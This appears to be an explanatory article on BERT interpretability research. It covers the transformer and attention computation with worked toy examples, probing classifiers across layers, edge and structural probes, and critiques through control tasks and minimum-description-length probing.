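# Probing, hidden-state analysis and attention patterns in BERT and similar models

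## BERT, its hidden states and its attention maps

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google published in 2018. It computes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for every word or word fragment in a passage. Each vector depends on both the word itself and the surrounding words. A small classifier on top can use these vectors, for example, to find the answer to a question in a passage or to sort film reviews into positive and negative. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported record results on eleven language tasks with this method.

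BERT performed well, but researchers did not know what the numbers in its vectors represented or how the model computed them. Research on these questions soon grew large enough to get its own name, BERTology. Some researchers trained small classifiers on the vectors, some measured how the vectors lie relative to one another, and others studied attention maps, which show how much each word's vector draws on every other word's. All of this work requires some knowledge of how a vector changes as it passes through the model.

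### Tokens, layers and hidden states

BERT is a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture for machine translation. In *Transformers*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call it the standard architecture for large language models.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". The tokenizer also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start of every input and [SEP] after each text segment, which lets a question and a passage form one sequence with a marker between them. A sequence can have up to 512 tokens.

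Each token enters the first layer as the sum of three vectors, one for the token's identity, one for its position and one for the segment it belongs to. The position vector is needed because attention alone does not account for order. Without it, shuffling the tokens in a sentence would reorder the resulting vectors but not change them.

A layer takes in one vector per token and returns a vector of the same length for each. The vector a layer returns for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. Many papers call it an embedding or a representation. In BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, each hidden state has 768 numbers. BERT-base has 12 layers, so each token has 12 hidden states in one pass.

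In each layer, attention heads first mix information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, in the same way at every position. Information can therefore move between tokens only through attention, which is the basic reason for looking at attention maps.

The attention step and the feed-forward step each add to their input rather than replace it. Vaswani and colleagues write the output of each step as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the incoming vector, Sublayer is the step itself, and LayerNorm rescales the sum. The "x +" is the residual connection, which carries the old hidden state into the new one. A token's own content therefore still reaches the next layer even if a head gives the token no weight on itself.

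### One row of attention, worked out

An attention head begins by making three shorter vectors from each token's hidden state, using three matrices whose entries come from training. These are the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine the weights, and the values are the content that the head passes on. With the queries of all tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, the head computes

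softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a query or key vector. For a single token this comes down to a few steps: take the dot product of its query with every key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), divide by √d_k, raise e to the power of each result, and divide each of these exponentials by their sum. The last two steps are the softmax.

In a toy example with invented numbers, an attention head with d_k = 4, so that √d_k = 2, processes the four-token input "[CLS] dogs bark [SEP]". The query of "bark" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

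| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| dogs | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| bark | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| [SEP] | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |

The exponentials add up to 13.83, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The head's output for "bark" is 0.07 times the value vector of [CLS], plus 0.53 times that of "dogs", plus 0.20 times each of the other two.

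Dividing by √d_k makes the weights less sharp. Without it, "dogs" would get 0.78 instead of 0.53. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. They suspected that when d_k is large, the dot products become large enough to push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which makes training difficult. In both sizes of BERT, d_k is 64, so the divisor is 8.

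The same keys serve for the other three tokens, each with its own query. With (1, 0, 1, 0) for [CLS], (0, 2, 2, 0) for "dogs" and (2, −2, 0, 2) for [SEP], the four rows make up the head's attention map for this input:

| From ↓ to → | [CLS] | dogs | bark | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| dogs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| bark | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| [SEP] | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

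Each row of the attention map sums to 1. Column totals vary, and a token that many others attend to has a high column total. The map is not symmetric, because queries and keys come from different matrices. For example, the attention weight from "dogs" to [SEP] is 0.07, while the weight from [SEP] to "dogs" is 0.24.

In *What Does BERT Look At* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues considered attention naturally interpretable because a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much one word counts in computing another word's next representation. This is closest to true in the first layer. In higher layers, the vector at the position of "dogs" already contains information from other tokens, so a weight of 0.53 on that position applies to the whole mixture.

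The heads of a layer work in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end, and one more matrix combines them into a vector of the original length. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total, and about 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in total, with hidden states of 1,024 numbers and about 340 million parameters. In BERT-base, an input of 128 tokens yields 144 maps of 16,384 weights each, about 2.4 million in total. That is too many for anyone to read, so any claim about what the heads do depends on how somebody chose or summarised the maps.

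### Training, and the difference from GPT

BERT is an encoder-only model, so each token can attend to every other token, before or after it. Models that generate text, such as OpenAI's GPT, are usually decoder-only. Their tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, because the model has to predict the next token and must not have access to it in the input. This takes a small change to the computation, in which the program sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity and the softmax turns them into zeros. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, show this in a four-by-four table of scores with the upper triangle blocked out.

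Under this restriction, [CLS] in the toy map above would give all of its weight to itself. "Dogs" would split its weight evenly between [CLS] and itself, "bark" would give 0.09 to [CLS], 0.67 to "dogs" and 0.24 to itself, and only the last row would stay the same. The restriction leaves nearly half of a decoder-only model's map empty. Every token can attend to the first position, but only the last token can attend to the last position. Comparisons between the two kinds of model have to account for these differences.

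BERT sees the words on both sides of each position, so predicting the next word would be useless as a training task because the answer is in the input. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict the original token at each of those positions. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. If "hairy" is picked in "my dog is hairy", the model usually gets "my dog is" plus the mask token, but sometimes gets "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. The mask token never occurs when people later use the model, and leaving some picked tokens unmasked reduces this mismatch. It also means that any unmasked token might be wrong or need predicting, so the model has to keep a vector informed by context for every token, masked or not.

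Switching from one-sided to two-sided context improved performance considerably. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version on the same data, and it scored 77.8 on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, compared with 87.9 for the two-sided model. Both models were trained without the second training task described next.

The second task was next-sentence prediction. The model received two segments and predicted whether the second followed the first in the source. "The man went to the store" might be paired with "he bought a gallon of milk" or with an unrelated line about penguins. Half of the pairs were genuine. The classifier for this task used only the final hidden state of [CLS], which encouraged the model to gather information from the whole input there. In the original experiments, removing the task lowered BERT-base's score by 3.5 points on one inference benchmark. But *A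 Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) cites several later studies in which removing it did no harm or helped slightly, and successors such as RoBERTa dropped it.

After pre-training, the user fine-tunes BERT for a particular task by adding an output layer and training all of the parameters a little further on labelled examples. This took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU (a specialised Google processor), whereas pre-training took four days on many of them. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, a finding about an attention head in the original BERT may not hold for a fine-tuned version, and vice versa.

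### Three questions

*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) divides BERTology into three questions: what knowledge BERT encodes, what its outputs are sensitive to, and what its attention heads attend to. The paper's own contribution is a statistical test for the roles of heads.

Researchers usually study what information BERT's hidden states contain by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden states as input while BERT itself stays frozen. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using the hidden states of layer 5, then layer 5 contains that information in some form. Devlin and colleagues had already done something similar as an engineering test. They froze BERT-base and trained a separate network on its hidden states to recognise names. Using the last four layers together, the network got an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, out of 100) of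 96.1, against 96.4 with full fine-tuning. The second-to-last layer alone gave 95.6, the last layer 94.9, and the input embeddings 91.0. So the hidden states held nearly everything the task needed, and the second-to-last layer was more useful than the last. But the separate network was a fairly large one, with two recurrent layers, so part of the score may be due to it rather than to BERT, a problem that affects probes generally.

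The second question calls for experiments. Pande and colleagues name ablation, in which the researcher disables a head or a layer and measures the effect on the output. One can also change the input, and Rogers and colleagues report two such results that are hard to reconcile with a naive view of what BERT knows. In one study, its predictions did not change when the experimenter shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects. In another, replacing the names in a coreference task (deciding which expressions refer to the same thing) changed 85% of the predictions. Pande and colleagues also place studies of the geometry of the vectors under this question, such as work on how a word's vector varies with its context. These studies are probably better read alongside the probes, since they describe hidden states and not outputs.

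The attention maps are the evidence for the third question. They show which tokens a head draws on, but testing whether the model's answer depends on that head requires an ablation.

The survey by Rogers and colleagues is the most useful single source on what was known about BERT in 2020. They reviewed more than 150 studies and still concluded that there were "more questions than answers about how BERT works". On their reading, hidden states contained a good deal of grammatical information, most prominently in the middle layers, while attention weights did not seem to encode sentence structure directly. The result with the shuffled words was hard to reconcile with that grammatical information. Either BERT's knowledge of syntax was incomplete or its tasks did not require it, and they thought the second more likely because extra training on parsing had made little difference to performance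 on other tasks. They also noted that far fewer papers had examined which information the model uses than which information it contains.

In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) complained that most research had focused on probes or hidden states, and that knowledge of attention patterns, the shapes that recur across attention maps, came from simple heuristics or manual labelling. They considered these methods error-prone and impossible to scale, so they clustered the 384 heads of BERT-large automatically.

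## What probing classifiers read from each layer

Researchers trained probes on the hidden states of every BERT layer to predict dozens of properties, such as a word's part of speech. The results showed roughly which layers grammatical information appears in.

Probing is older than BERT. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In his formal definition, the original model f maps an input x to an output, f_l(x) is what layer l produces for x, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. For BERT, x is a passage, f_l(x) is the set of hidden states at layer l, and z might be a tag such as "noun".

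The model f and the probe g train on separate datasets, D_O and D_P, so Belinkov writes the probe's score as Perf(g, f, D_O, D_P). A different g or D_P would have given a different score, though papers often report it as a fact about f alone. The probe's input, f_l(x), can be any internal output of the model, so the definition also covers the probe that Clark and colleagues trained on attention weights.

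### One experiment, step by step

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) probed BERT and several other models on seventeen tasks. One of the simplest was part-of-speech tagging, where the property z was each word's tag in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically annotated English text.

The experimenter freezes BERT so that training the probe cannot change the hidden states, then saves each sentence's hidden states at every layer. Layer 0 is the input embedding, before any attention. When the tokenizer splits a word, experimenters often average the vectors of its pieces to get one vector for the whole word.

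Then the experimenter trains a separate probe for each layer. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which multiply each number in the vector by a weight, add up the results for each tag and choose the tag with the highest total. Finally, the experimenter scores the probes on new sentences. For BERT-base, accuracy was 90.0% at layer 0, 93.8% at layer 1, 97.0% at layer 6 and 96.1% at layer 12.

These numbers are hard to interpret without baselines. The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. A better one for this task is a linear probe on static word vectors, which reached 90.5% accuracy with the widely used GloVe vectors. Most English words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere, so a probe can label most of them correctly from the word alone. Context still matters a good deal, since the error rate falls from 9.5% with GloVe to about 3% with layer 6.

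Another baseline is a model with the same architecture but random weights, which shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the probe's own training. Its results depend on which weights are random. Liu and colleagues tested an entirely untrained version of ELMo, a recurrent network that preceded BERT. Its first recurrent layer averaged 39.3 across tasks, compared with 60.6 for GloVe word vectors. But a network that keeps good word vectors and has random weights only in the layers above them can do very well.

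### Ten properties of a sentence

The second kind of random baseline produced some of the oddest results in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). They studied recurrent and convolutional networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. None of these was a transformer, but their ten probing tasks became a standard set. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a corpus of books, with equal numbers of examples per class.

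The table gives accuracies for a recurrent encoder before and after training on English–French translation, and for a simple average of the static word vectors.

| What the probe predicts | Majority class | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six bands | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
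| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Whether a noun or verb is an intruder | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
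| Whether two clauses are swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

A probe can predict the tense of the main verb accurately even if the encoder hasn't identified that verb. Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can do well by predicting the most common tense. The encoder's accuracy of 89.5% is only slightly higher than the 89.1% from averaging the word vectors, which ignores grammar.

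The intruder task should be much harder, because it often requires judging whether a word is plausible in its context, but the encoder scored 73.3% even before translation training and 73.2% after it. Without the untrained baseline, a reader could easily have credited translation training with teaching the encoder semantic knowledge. After training, the probe was also worse at recovering which words a sentence contained.

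Some scores exceed the human estimate. For tense and number, one of the researchers checked an automatic parser's labels in a sample of 200 sentences, and the estimate is the share judged correct. A probe that scores higher is either reproducing some of the parser's errors or benefiting from noise in that small sample.

### Edge probing

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) probed the vectors of individual words and phrases, because a single vector for a whole sentence does not show which words carry the information. They called this format edge probing. Each example consists of one or two spans of words and a label. For instance, a probe given only the vectors of "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" might have to predict that the second is the thing eaten. Any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from the encoder.

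The probe combines the vectors in each span into one by a learned weighted average, joins the results and passes them through a two-layer network. The lexical baseline uses the same probe on the model's input embeddings, which contain no context. These are the F1 scores for BERT-large:

| Task | What the probe predicts | Input embeddings | All layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Tag of a word | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
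| Constituents | Type of a phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | Grammatical link between two words | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Entities | Person, organisation, place and so on | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles | Attributes such as whether a participant is aware | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
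| Relations | Real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helped mostly with syntax and less with meaning. That fits ELMo fairly well, since context added 13.6 points on dependencies and 8.7 on coreference, but BERT-large gained almost equally on both. On a harder coreference test with ambiguous pronouns, BERT-large scored only 61.4, with a confidence interval of about ±6 points.

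Simple word cues can also account for much of ELMo's large gain on relations. The word "caused" strongly suggests a cause-and-effect relation, and adding a list of the words in the sentence to the lexical baseline recovered more than 70% of the gain. Much of the useful context was close by in other tasks too. A baseline using one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap to ELMo on average, and one using two on each side closed 79%. Coreference depended more on distant words.

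### The average layer of a task

For BERT, edge probing worked better with a mixture of all the layers than with the top layer joined to the input embeddings. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used this mixture to estimate which layers hold each kind of information. The title refers to the traditional design of language software, in which one program tags parts of speech, the next parses the sentence, and later ones identify semantic roles and coreference.

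For token i, the input to the probe is

γ (s_0 h_i^(0) + s_1 h_i^(1) + … + s_L h_i^(L))

where h_i^(l) is the hidden state at layer l, γ is a scaling factor, and the mixing weights s_0 to s_L are positive and sum to 1. The probe learns these weights along with its other parameters. The centre of gravity, which is one kind of average layer, is then 0·s_0 + 1·s_1 + … + L·s_L. A task with most of its weight on high layers has a high centre of gravity.

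The second measure uses a series of probes. The first has access only to layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. Let Δ_l be the rise in F1 from adding layer l. The expected layer is

(1·Δ_1 + 2·Δ_2 + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L)

The part-of-speech scores from Liu and colleagues can illustrate the arithmetic, although their probes used one layer at a time. Accuracy rose by 3.81, 1.96, 0.32, 0.49, 0.11 and 0.27 points at layers 1 through 6 respectively. The sum of each gain times its layer number is 12.82, and dividing that by the total gain of 6.96 gives an expected layer of about 1.8. Accuracy peaked at layer 6, so the two ways of locating a property can differ considerably even on the same scores.

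In BERT-large, both measures ordered the tasks from earliest to latest as part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order. But the two measures placed the tasks at different depths. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy examples that can be classified from shallow cues. About 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0.

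Not every task had a clear location. The mixing weights for relations and proto-roles were nearly uniform. Perfectly uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 would give a centre of gravity of 12, even though layer 12 had no more weight than any other. Entities had a low expected layer because many entities were easy to label, but the scores kept improving in higher layers.

The order is also an average over many examples, and single sentences can differ from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. Once the semantic-role probe identified Toronto as what was smoked, the entity label changed to organisation, meaning the sports team. The probes therefore identified the semantic role, a late step in the pipeline, before the correct entity type, an earlier step. The researchers picked such cases from sentences with ambiguous annotations,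 so the examples show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

### The best layer, and how much it matters

Liu and colleagues published scores for every layer, so readers can check how sharply the layers differ. The selected BERT-base results below are all accuracies or F1 scores out of 100.

| Property | Layer 0 | Best layer | Score at best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.0 | 6 | 97.0 | 96.1 |
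| Semantic tag (the word's role in the meaning) | 82.3 | 6 | 93.7 | 92.3 |
| Boundaries of short phrases | 69.9 | 7 | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| Type of grammatical link between two words | 83.5 | 8 | 95.9 | 94.8 |
| Type of semantic link between two words | 80.4 | 8 | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| Whether a grammatical link exists | 83.0 | 9 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| Named entities | 53.5 | 9 | 82.7 | 80.6 |
| Coreference | 74.9 | 11 | 76.9 | 76.8 |

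Part of speech peaks at an earlier layer than coreference, as in the pipeline. But semantic tags peak at the same layer as parts of speech, and semantic links at the same layer as grammatical ones, so this table does not support a general rule that meaning comes after grammar. The peaks are also rather flat. Part-of-speech accuracy varies by less than 0.6 points between layers 4 and 11, so it would be misleading to say simply that layer 6 encodes part of speech.

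Coreference results need particular caution, because Liu and colleagues' linear probe scored only 2 points higher on the best layer of BERT-base than on the input embeddings. Edge probing had found a gain of about 15 points for a model of the same size, but its probe had more layers and combined all the words in each expression, so the disagreement probably has more to do with the probes than with BERT. The linear probe gives a clearer result in BERT-large, where coreference rises from 73.8 at layer 0 to 81.1 at layer 21, well after part of speech peaks at layers 13 and 14.

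A separate test on ELMo shows how much the choice of probe matters. The task was to predict the type of phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree. A linear probe scored 67.5, a probe with one hidden layer 78.8, and a probe with a small recurrent network 85.0. The last two had nearly the same number of parameters, but only the recurrent one could combine information from several words. A low linear score can therefore mean that the information is hard to extract from the word's vector or is not in that vector.

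Liu and colleagues also objected to the idea that the upper layers exist to encode meaning. They found that the middle layers of transformers were usually the most useful across tasks, and thought the upper layers probably contained some semantic information because it happened to help with the pre-training task. Devlin and colleagues' experiment with frozen BERT fits this view, since the last layer was not the best for recognising names.

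In *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) found surface features such as sentence length in the bottom layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top, with information about phrases in the lower layers. They also found that BERT needed deeper layers for subject–verb agreement when the subject and verb were far apart. These findings broadly support the pipeline's order.

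Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined both papers and concluded that such a clean separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using their probe, GridLoc, which also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found stronger regularities than layer depth. They still considered BERT's structure linguistically grounded. Their criticism seems right about sharp boundaries between layers, because the peaks are so flat and depend so much on the measure. There is better support for the weaker claim that local grammatical information tends to become available before coreference in BERT.

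### Parse trees as distances

The probes described so far predict one label at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the vectors of a sentence contain its whole parse tree. In a dependency tree, every word except the main one links to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

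Their structural probe is a matrix B that transforms every hidden state in the same way. For words i and j, the predicted distance is the squared length of the transformed difference:

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B to minimise the absolute difference between this number and the true distance, over all pairs of words in many parsed sentences. The same B has to work for every sentence, including new ones.

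Take "Dogs near cats bark". In one common scheme, "dogs" depends on "bark", "near" on "dogs" and "cats" on "near". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden states have four entries and that B keeps the first three and drops the last:

| Word | Hidden state h | Transformed vector Bh |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0, 0, 4) | (1, 0, 0) |
| near | (1, 1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| cats | (1, 1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 1) |
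| bark | (0, 0, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 0) |

For "dogs" and "bark", the difference between the hidden states is (1, 0, 0, 6), with a squared length of 37. After the transformation it is (1, 0, 0), with a squared length of 1. Doing this for every pair gives:

| Pair | Positions apart | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, near | 1 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
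| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| dogs, bark | 3 | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| near, cats | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| near, bark | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| cats, bark | 1 | 3 | 28 | 3 |

After the transformation, the squared distances match the tree exactly. A program can recover the tree with Prim's algorithm, which starts at any word and repeatedly adds the closest unconnected word. Starting from "bark", it adds "dogs", then "near", then "cats", which gives the correct links. On the original vectors, it would have linked "bark" to "near" and "dogs" to "cats".

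The example also shows why the distance is squared. Each link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. This works for any tree if there are enough dimensions. Ordinary distances would not match the number of links, since "bark" and "cats" are three links apart but the ordinary distance between their transformed vectors is √3, or about 1.7.

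Hewitt and Manning found such a transformation for both ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. They found another in which the squared length of a word's own vector gives its depth in the tree. In the example, one transformation happens to serve both purposes, with "bark" at depth 0 and "cats" at depth 3.

The structural probe recovers only part of a parse. It estimates the distance between two words, which is the same in both directions, so it does not show which word depends on the other. It also does not show whether a noun is a subject or an object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) pointed out these limitations and aimed to represent the type and direction of a link as well.

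A more serious concern is that words close together in the tree are often close together in the sentence. In the example, linking each word to its neighbour gets two of the three links right. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether structural probes find abstract syntax or depend on simpler cues. It tests the effects of word distance, depth in the tree and how unpredictable a word is for the model.

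### Building up the tree, and models after BERT

*Derivational Probing* (2025) combined the structural probe with the expected layer to find out which parts of a syntax tree appear first. It used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and scored each layer by the share of correct links. It compared links within local phrases, such as "the concert", with links between the main verb and its direct dependents.

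In both sizes of BERT, the links around the main verb had the highest expected layer, and the links inside phrases generally came earlier. This extends the pipeline idea from separate tasks to the parts of one tree. Here too, some of the order may reflect word distance rather than grammar, because links inside a phrase tend to be short, while a verb can be several words away from its object.

*Derivational Probing* also tested subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in 984 of 1,000 cases. The links around the verb appeared at different layers in successes and failures, even when the final tree was correct. For BERT-base, this comparison is based on 16 failures, and it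 does not show that the difference in layers caused them.

That paper's main results are all for BERT. It treats GPT-2 as a side case because in a left-to-right model the tree develops across words as well as across layers. For the same reason, it is risky to assume that BERT's order applies to later decoder-only models.

Liu and colleagues' scores for OpenAI's first GPT model give reason for doubt. Part of speech peaked at layers 4 and 5, roughly as expected. But coreference peaked at layer 5, with 76.1, while the score for whether a grammatical link exists peaked later, at layer 9. By layer 12, coreference had fallen to 70.4, below its score at layer 0. This reverses part of the order found in BERT, though the probe was linear and the early rise in coreference was small. None of these studies settles whether the order holds in the far larger decoder-only models in use in 2026.

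## What a successful probe does and does not show

A linear probe can identify a word's part of speech from BERT's layer 6 with 97% accuracy. This does not show that BERT represents parts of speech or uses them to predict words. The probe may have learned to tag words from its own training data, and its accuracy does not measure how much training it needed. Even information that is easy to extract may play no role in BERT's predictions.

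### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from grammar. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. They call this a control task. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe can do well only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising its tag.

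Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang's figures come from the first layer of ELMo, not from BERT:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on real tags but is far better at memorising random tags, so its small advantage may come from the probe rather than from ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not help here, and selectivity fell slightly to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

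A probe with low selectivity could have memorised its answers, but low selectivity doesn't prove that it did. For BERT, this concern applies more to edge probing than to Liu and colleagues' linear probes. Even there, memorising words can't easily explain BERT's gains over the input embeddings, since a word's identity should be at least as easy to read from the embeddings.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to pick the word that each word depends on. The control task randomly assigns each vocabulary item one of three rules: always choose itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by combining their vectors through one matrix, had a selectivity of 6.6 by default and 16.7 with dropout. (The paper's text gives 16.7 for the default probe, but its table does not.) A probe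 with one hidden layer scored higher on the random rules (93.0) than on the real dependencies (92.3). Hewitt and Liang still saw a use for such probes, because a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax trees.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. These are the linear probe's results on parts of speech, with the accuracy on random tags worked out by subtraction:

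| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity, a strong clue to part of speech, is easier to read from layer 1 because it is closer to the word vectors. Layer 2 also looks barely better than an untrained layer until one takes the random tags into account. They describe layer 2 as consistently more selective than layer 1 across all probes, but their bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

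BERT's layers often differ by similarly small amounts, and some of those gaps could reflect how easily a probe can identify the word.

### Counting the effort in bits

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed a few hundred examples and the other needed a million. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that takes this into account. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the vectors for a set of words, but only the sender has the tags. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the tags.

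If all 45 tags are equally likely, sending each one takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits. A good probe reduces this number. If it gives the correct tag probability p, sending the tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, and sending its weights would also take bits.

Online coding gets round this. The two sides agree beforehand on the probe's design, its starting weights and its training procedure. Then they proceed in blocks:

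1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags at 5.5 bits each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those tags.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, up to 0.2% of the data.
4. Both sides train a new probe on everything sent so far, and the process repeats with blocks that roughly double in size until the receiver has all the tags.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block)

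where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, K is the number of possible tags, and p_i is the probability that the i-th probe gives to the correct tags of the block after it. The code is short if the probe picks up the pattern from few examples, because it then encodes all the later blocks cheaply. Random tags have no such pattern. Each new word's tag is a surprise however many other words the probe has seen.

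Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths are in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

If all tags were equally likely throughout, the code would take about 5,100 kilobits. The code lengths show that random tags were much harder to learn than real ones from ELMo's layer 0 word vectors, although accuracy alone would suggest that these vectors encode random tags better.

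Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on layer 0. Accuracy was no higher for the real tags than for random ones in eight of them, while the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten. Changing the random seed could swap the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length. Code lengths from a second method, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, followed the same trends.

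Code length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a different dataset, the probe's accuracy at tagging parts of speech was 97.8% with ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when everything above the word vectors had random weights. But the code was about 50% longer for the random version, at 294 kilobits against 192.

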